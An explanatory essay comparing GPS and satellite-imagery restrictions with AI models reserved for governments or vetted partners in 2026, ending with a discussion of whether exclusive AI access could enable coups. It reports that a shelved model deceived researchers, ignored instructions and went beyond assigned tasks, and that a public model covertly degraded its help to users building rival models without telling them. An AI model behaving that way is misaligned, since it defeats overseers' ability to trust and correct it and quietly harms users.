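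In September 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal, which made the end of that practice permanent, according to *Selective Availability*, a page in the government's GPS archive. The armed forces kept their encrypted signal, which an enemy can't easily imitate and which US forces can use while jamming the civilian signal around them. The military's main advantage is now that it can navigate where it has stopped others from doing so, rather than greater accuracy.

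### Limits on satellite photographs

The resolution of a satellite photograph is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up about 8 pixels in a one-metre image, 32 in a half-metre image and 130 in a quarter-metre image.

American companies could not sell one-metre satellite images until the 1990s. By 1992 a French company was selling ten-metre images and Russia was selling two-metre ones, and American firms wanted to compete. In March 1994 President Clinton issued a directive that opened the way for the Commerce Department to license one-metre satellites, but the government kept the power to restrict imaging during a crisis, a power that became known as shutter control. The first of these satellites, Ikonos, reached orbit in 1999.

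The licences also limited how sharp images could be. The GeoEye-1 satellite, launched in 2008, could take images with a resolution of 41 centimetres. The US government received them at that resolution, but the satellite's owner had to reduce them to 50 centimetres for ordinary customers. As with GPS, the public received a deliberately worsened version, but here customers could not undo the change. If a company merges four pixels into one with their average brightness, for example, nobody can work out the original four values from the average. A customer who wanted the lost detail needed an image from another satellite.

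Foreign companies increasingly supplied high-resolution satellite images. In June 2014 the US Commerce Department let DigitalGlobe, the leading American seller, offer images as sharp as 25 centimetres, starting six months after its newest satellite began operating. The company had argued that it risked losing customers to foreign competitors.

A separate limit applied to images of Israel. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those commercially available from other countries, and officials set the limit at two metres. The limit would change only when officials acknowledged that foreign supply had changed, and they kept it at two metres for years after foreign companies began selling half-metre images. Two archaeologists, Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley, pointed out the discrepancy in a 2018 paper, and officials changed the limit to 40 centimetres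 in 2020.

A new licensing rule in 2020 applied a similar test to the whole industry. Satellites whose images are much the same as those from foreign sellers now face the fewest conditions. If a satellite has a capability that no competitor offers, the government may impose temporary limits, for a year at first and three years at most. In 2023 the department removed 39 conditions from existing licences. Umbra, a radar-imaging company, could then sell images at a resolution of 16 centimetres, compared with its previous limit of 25.

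A government can also reserve images by buying them. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, its mapping agency bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of Afghanistan for about $1.9 million a month. Shutter control would have had the same effect, but news organisations might have challenged it in court as a restriction on free speech. The purchase worked because no other commercial satellite then took such sharp images, so the agency had to pay only one seller. It let the deal end after about two months.

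In September 2026 Planet Labs, an American satellite company, announced that Germany's interior ministry would get exclusive use of satellites whose cameras its agencies can direct (Planet Labs, *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access*, 2026). The contract reserves the satellites' time but doesn't stop anyone from buying pictures of the same places from another satellite.

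### The images withheld during the Iran war

When the war began on 28 February 2026, journalists used commercial satellite images to check the governments' claims. On 2 March, before the Pentagon had given details, CNN showed the damage at a site in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Several outlets also used images to show that a strike on an Iranian school had probably been American, which the Pentagon initially disputed.

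Planet Labs had supplied many of these images. In early March it began delaying new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days, then extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government, but that no government had required the change. Vantor, formerly DigitalGlobe, also restricted some images and said it had made the decision independently.

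On 5 April, Planet told customers it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding region, including those it had already taken since 9 March. This time it said the US government had asked it to do so. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this seemed to be the first time a company had closed off such a large region.

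The restrictions have since only partly loosened. Planet released about 250,000 images of Iran in July, according to Israel National News. However, LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), citing the BBC's findings, reported that limits remained on most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet's restrictions covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

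Officials fear that Iran could use satellite images to find and attack American forces. The concern is serious because even an old photograph can show where a building stands, and a new one can show whether a missile hit it. The researcher Ollie Ballinger argues that the government is also hiding information from the public (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*). According to Abdel-Ghani (2026, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*), the images had shown more damage to American bases than the government had acknowledged. The restrictions also cover places with no official American presence, which is hard to explain by the risk to American troops. This doesn't prove that the government intends to conceal anything, but the restrictions that protect soldiers also make it harder to check what those soldiers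 have done.

The government apparently did not need shutter control, because it is the companies' largest customer. An imagery expert told the BBC that a company with military contracts may comply voluntarily for reasons "driven by commercial incentives" (UNN, *Satellite imagery provider restricted access to Iran images under US pressure*). The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry.

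Customers found partial substitutes. The BBC and The New York Times turned to suppliers outside the United States, according to *Humanitarian organizations have expressed concern over Iran's restrictions on satellite imagery*. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily supply images of the same areas (NEWSru.co.il, *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока*, 2026).

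But journalists who switch from an American supplier to a foreign one may still face restrictions. In October the investigative group Bellingcat reported that, beginning in March, free European satellite images of Gaza and nearby areas were delayed by about an extra 24 hours. The European Commission confirmed that it restricts some images but did not specify where (Libnanews, *Satellite images*, 2026). In July the EU had published a decision to delay images of the Gulf of Oman at American request, though it later withdrew the text.

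### Why some limits ended and others returned

Foreign competition was the main reason the limits on image sharpness ended. Once customers could buy equally sharp photographs from a French company, the American limit reduced American firms' sales and kept very little secret. Congress and the Commerce Department eventually wrote this reasoning into their rules.

Differential correction had made Selective Availability largely ineffective by 1995, but the Pentagon kept it until it had another way to deny the signal to an enemy. A government can keep a restriction even after a workaround has made it less effective. The Gulf War had given the Pentagon a more immediate reason to switch Selective Availability off, because the restriction was hurting its own soldiers.

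The government still has far sharper images than it lets companies sell, because it runs its own spy satellites. It can also ask companies to withhold images in wartime. It has less control over ordinary commercial images in peacetime, when there are more sellers and a weaker case for secrecy.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The two kinds of restriction have rough equivalents in AI. Under Selective Availability, the signal civilians received still contained the accurate position, which they could recover by subtracting the added error. A public model with strong safeguards is similar, because a clever prompt may bring out the restricted ability. Prompts are less dependable than subtraction, though, and a developer can block any it discovers.

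A government version with different weights is more like the reduced-resolution satellite photograph, because no prompt can give the public model an ability it never learned. The public would need another developer to train a model with that ability, just as a customer who wanted a sharper photograph needed another satellite.

A government that applied the 2020 satellite rule's approach to AI could restrict a model only while no foreign developer offered one as capable. Comparing models would be harder than comparing satellite images, which officials can judge by resolution, because one model may be better at finding software flaws and another at writing code to exploit them. Officials would have to decide which abilities matter and test both models for each.

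A government would also have trouble cutting off access to AI in only one region. The Pentagon could do this with GPS by jamming the signal, which is why it could give the world accurate GPS. The developer of a closed model can close accounts, but when the government ordered Anthropic to shut out foreigners in the June 2026 export-control letter, the company had to shut out everyone. Nobody can recall published weights. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to keep restrictions on AI than the Pentagon had to keep them on GPS.

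The largest difference from frontier AI is in what an outsider can measure. In the 1990s anyone could put a GPS receiver on a surveyed point for a day and record how far its readings strayed. Civilians could also compare those readings with ones taken during the months when the Pentagon stopped degrading the signal. A customer could check the resolution of a satellite photograph by counting the pixels across something of known width, such as a runway. Zerbini and Fradley could show without secret documents that the limit on images of Israel was out of date, because foreign companies advertised what they sold.

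Outsiders can't measure the difference between Claude Gov and the public Claude in this way, because they can test only the public one. They have to trust Anthropic's own results for the access tiers of its cyber programme.

This contrast applies only to the GPS signals and photographs available to the public. Outsiders could not measure the quality of images from America's own spy satellites either, until President Trump posted one of a damaged Iranian launch pad in August 2019. From that single picture, analysts estimated a resolution of about 10 centimetres, much sharper than anything on sale at the time.

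A single leaked answer from an AI model would reveal much less. Suppose a public model succeeds at a hacking task in 30 per cent of attempts and a reserved one in 60 per cent. One success could easily have come from either. The public model would succeed six or more times in ten only about 5 per cent of the time, so a record of ten attempts could start to distinguish them. But someone leaking the reserved model's most impressive result would probably leave out the failures.

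## Does any reserved AI capability stay out of public reach?

An outsider who can't test a reserved model can often find out when its developer announced it and when the public got something similar. The table gives these dates for the main cases. Where the public had no known equivalent by 1 December 2026, the interval runs from the announcement to that date.

Only GPT-5.6 has an exact public equivalent, because OpenAI released to the public the same model that selected partners already had. For the other reserved models, calling a public model "equivalent" means judging that it does the same kind of work about as well.

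| Reserved capability | Reserved from | First public equivalent | Interval | Still reserved on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, general work | 7 April 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June (judgement) | 63 days | Nothing significant |
| Mythos Preview, cyberattack skills | 7 April 2026 | None known | 238 days so far | Exploit writing and penetration testing, except for verified users |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | The same model, 9 July | 13 days | A version with fewer cyber refusals |
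| GPT-6 Astra, advanced cyber functions | 3 September 2026 | None known | 89 days so far | These functions, except for approved defenders |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved | 28 September 2026, when the press reported it | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November (judgement) | 50 days | GPT-6.1 itself |
| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | 6 October 2026 at the latest | None known | 56 days so far | The model, though many of its proofs are public |
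| Anthropic's internal Model 3 | August or September 2026 | Fable 5.2, 9 November (judgement) | About 6 to 14 weeks | Some skill at AI research |
| Anthropic's internal Model 4 | September or October 2026 | None known | 1 to 3 months so far | The whole model |
| Claude Gov | March 2025 | Impossible to establish from outside | About 21 months so far | Custom weights and fewer refusals |

### Restricted models and their public equivalents

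The Tech Portal's *Anthropic introduces 'Claude Mythos 5' and 'Claude Fable 5'* (2026) gives Anthropic's own scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Mythos Preview scored 77.8 per cent and Fable 5 scored 80.3 per cent. By this measure, the public could buy a slightly better programming model in June than Anthropic's partners had received in April. But the US government suspended Fable three days after its release, so the public didn't get lasting access until 30 June, 84 days after the partners got theirs.

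In Anthropic's tests, the Mythos models often completed offensive cyber tasks, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked nearly all such results, according to Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained*. Many more people can now apply for access to these functions, but ordinary subscribers still can't use them.

Ordinary subscribers already use a model that is more skilled at multi-stage cyberattacks than a recent restricted one, and only its safeguards prevent them from using that skill. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent on a test of these attacks, while Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off.

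A developer can also add a restricted version after the public release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. It released the model to the public on 9 July. A month later, it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version, because many of them had complained of high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed Astra because of its hacking ability.

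Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reported that approved members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme could use Astra for authorised vulnerability research on the day it came out, 3 September. The public version refuses tasks such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart.

On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, describes as a version of Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* calls it a model "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities" while staying within the limits that researchers set. If OpenAI trained it separately, its weights differ from those of the public Astra, whereas Fable and Mythos are the same model. The extra training may have improved its skill at these tasks, its adherence to the limits, or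 both.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some models don't reach even vetted customers. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but reportedly canceled the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards.

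OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, OpenAI says it scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, it doesn't show whether the public now has a model as capable as the shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been more capable than GPT-6.2, but a model that deceives its users is of doubtful value even to the company that holds it.

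OpenAI has shared the mathematics model's results but not the model. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts written by the model, The Next Web reported. Mathematicians can read and build on these proofs, but they can't ask the model about their own problems. OpenAI chose the questions the model worked on, and has reserved that choice along with the model.

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's internal models because the company let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigate its research for 11 weeks. METR's report of 5 November mentions three unreleased models that Anthropic had built over the previous six months, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

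Four days after the report, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz identifies them as variants of Model 3. He also quotes a statement that the early version METR examined was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released.

That difference was at least partly deliberate. Help Net Security reports that during training Anthropic limited the new models' gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models and making AI chips run more efficiently. Anthropic says the new models are roughly as good as Opus 5.5 in these areas. Because the limit comes from training, switching off classifiers wouldn't remove it, and it applies to vetted Mythos customers too. This is some of the best evidence of a capability being reserved through a model's weights, in this case for the developer itself.

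Claude Gov also has its own weights. A public Claude model of late 2026 is very likely better at most work than the Claude Gov of March 2025, because Anthropic has released several generations since then. But Anthropic can update Claude Gov too, and outsiders can't compare it with the public models.

### How much capability is a two-month lead?

The intervals can be converted into a rough measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 37 standard tests into a single score called the Capabilities Index, as Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best model's score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. If a reserved model is *m* months ahead of the public one, its lead is therefore about

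14 × (*m* ÷ 12) points.

Two months corresponds to about 2.3 points, and four months to about 4.7. OpenAI's partners had exclusive access to GPT-5.6 for 13 days, which corresponds to half a point.

The formula assumes steady progress, but capability can jump when a new model arrives. Todd wrote that outside estimates put Mythos on the trend of Epoch's index, while Anthropic's own version of the index put it above the trend. Early users of a model that is above the trend get a larger capability lead than the average rate of progress suggests.

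Progress may also be speeding up. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models, including the unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on Anthropic's version of the index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the rate on Epoch's index rose by the same factor, a two-month lead would equal about 4.4 points.

A difference in safeguards may not show up in this calculation. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. But when Anthropic tested its access tiers on cyberattacks, the safeguards blocked every attempt under ordinary access and none under Red Team Access. An index of general ability would show almost no difference, even though only the user with Red Team Access could use the model for this task.

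Secret data has a similar effect. Suppose a tax authority connects a year-old model to twenty years of confidential returns and uses it to find restaurants that are hiding income. The public may have a model that scores 14 points higher, but that model can't find them without the returns. The authority keeps its advantage as long as the returns stay confidential, no matter how many models developers release.

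Tools and computing power can also preserve an advantage. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies have stronger models than the public and run them with something like 10,000 times more computing power. The number is a rough guess, but a company that can run a thousand copies of a model on one problem can do things that a subscriber with the same model can't.

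### Why capabilities spread or stay reserved

Developers have to pay for training, and a few hundred vetted customers bring in less than the whole market. A company that kept its best general model for a few clients would also lose sales to rivals, which compete on price. On 9 November, Anthropic cut the price of its best public model to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Eight days later, OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices.

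Developers also compete with their own earlier models. Anthropic launched Opus 5 in July, less than two months after Fable 5, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as cheaper to run and better at many tasks.

Developers also need data from ordinary users to learn how well their safeguards work. Anthropic kept Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to reduce false alarms, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Vetted customers can't provide all of this data because they face different classifiers.

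The main reason for holding a capability back is the risk of misuse, which often justifies only a delay. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes advanced cyber abilities as already spreading. If that is right, restrictions can't keep these abilities from attackers permanently.

A state order can work faster than any of these pressures, as the suspension of Fable showed. But state involvement doesn't always delay a release. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures.

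Classified training data is a more lasting obstacle, because a developer can't sell the public a model whose weights might reveal secrets. Competition doesn't remove this obstacle, since rivals can't get the data either.

Scarce computing power can keep a model from people who are formally allowed to use it. Anthropic included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June and planned to charge separately for it afterwards, until it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Subscribers can now use Fable 5.2, so this obstacle has eased.

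A developer may also want to keep an ability from its rivals. iTnews reported that Fable 5 had a hidden mechanism that detected users building a competing frontier model and made Fable less useful to them without notifying them. An outsider who tested Fable on such work could therefore have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability.

Nobody can restrict a model in these ways once its weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

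### Could exclusive access help someone seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most serious argument against reserving AI capability. People who try to seize power have always needed helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and coups fail when enough helpers refuse. An AI system better than the best human experts at strategy, cyberattacks and weapons design could do much of these helpers' work, so a small group would need far less cooperation.

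"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Exclusive access would enable a coup only if the group's AI were far ahead of everyone else's. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen if AI takes over AI research, because a lead of a few months would then represent much more progress. For example, if progress became ten times faster, a two-month lead would equal a 20-month lead at today's pace. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup.

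*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives reasons to doubt that such a lead would bring power so quickly. It distinguishes between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. The paper also distinguishes capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A model may produce an excellent plan that nobody can or will carry out.

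The record of 2025 and 2026 is most informative about the speed of adoption. The Pentagon took more than half a year both to give its staff ChatGPT and to move its classified work off Claude, and typical users of its unclassified AI platform used it only occasionally. An organisation this slow would struggle to gain a decisive advantage from a two-month lead, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

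Davidson and colleagues could reply that plotters wouldn't have to wait for a whole ministry to change its habits. A small group can adopt a tool quickly, and AI developers already have. METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, where staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but these staff clearly weren't slow to adopt AI. Adoption therefore seems slow in large public bodies but fast at AI developers, one of the places Davidson and colleagues worry about most.

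Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI research is an unusually easy case, because researchers can run an experiment and check the score the same day. METR's estimate also covers only progress on well-specified tasks. People plotting a coup have to predict how thousands of soldiers, judges and journalists will react, and they can't test those predictions before they act.

The general leads in the table mostly lasted weeks or a few months, and several were shared. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos by June, and the Pentagon buys from several competing developers. The exceptions are models that a single company keeps for its own staff, such as Model 4. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among independent parties so that no small group has sole access.

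A short lead could still be enough if its benefits outlast it. Suppose officers planning a coup get a model two weeks before anyone else and use it to find flaws in the army's messaging system. They break in and create accounts for themselves. When the model becomes public, the army's engineers use it to find and repair the same flaws, but the officers may still have access through their accounts.

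The officers' lead is also narrow, since it only helps them break into computers. On the night of the coup they could block messages or send false orders, which might decide the outcome if they already had loyal troops near the capital. But the lead probably couldn't replace soldiers, because the officers would still need people to occupy the ministries, and commanders who distrusted an order could check it by phone or in person.

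Davidson and colleagues could say that this objection holds only while armies consist of people. If autonomous weapons did much of the fighting, whoever controlled their software might not need loyal soldiers. The restricted releases of 2026 show who had a model and for how long, but not whether a model can replace the people who might refuse an order.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that confine powerful models to a few approved holders, partly because such policies concentrate power. Davidson and colleagues are more worried about what AI will soon be able to do, but they also don't want one group to hold it alone. They disagree mainly about urgency, and much of that disagreement depends on how far developers' internal models are ahead of public ones and how quickly the gap is growing.

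The public can't check this properly. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a stronger reason to keep the details from competitors than from Congress. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.
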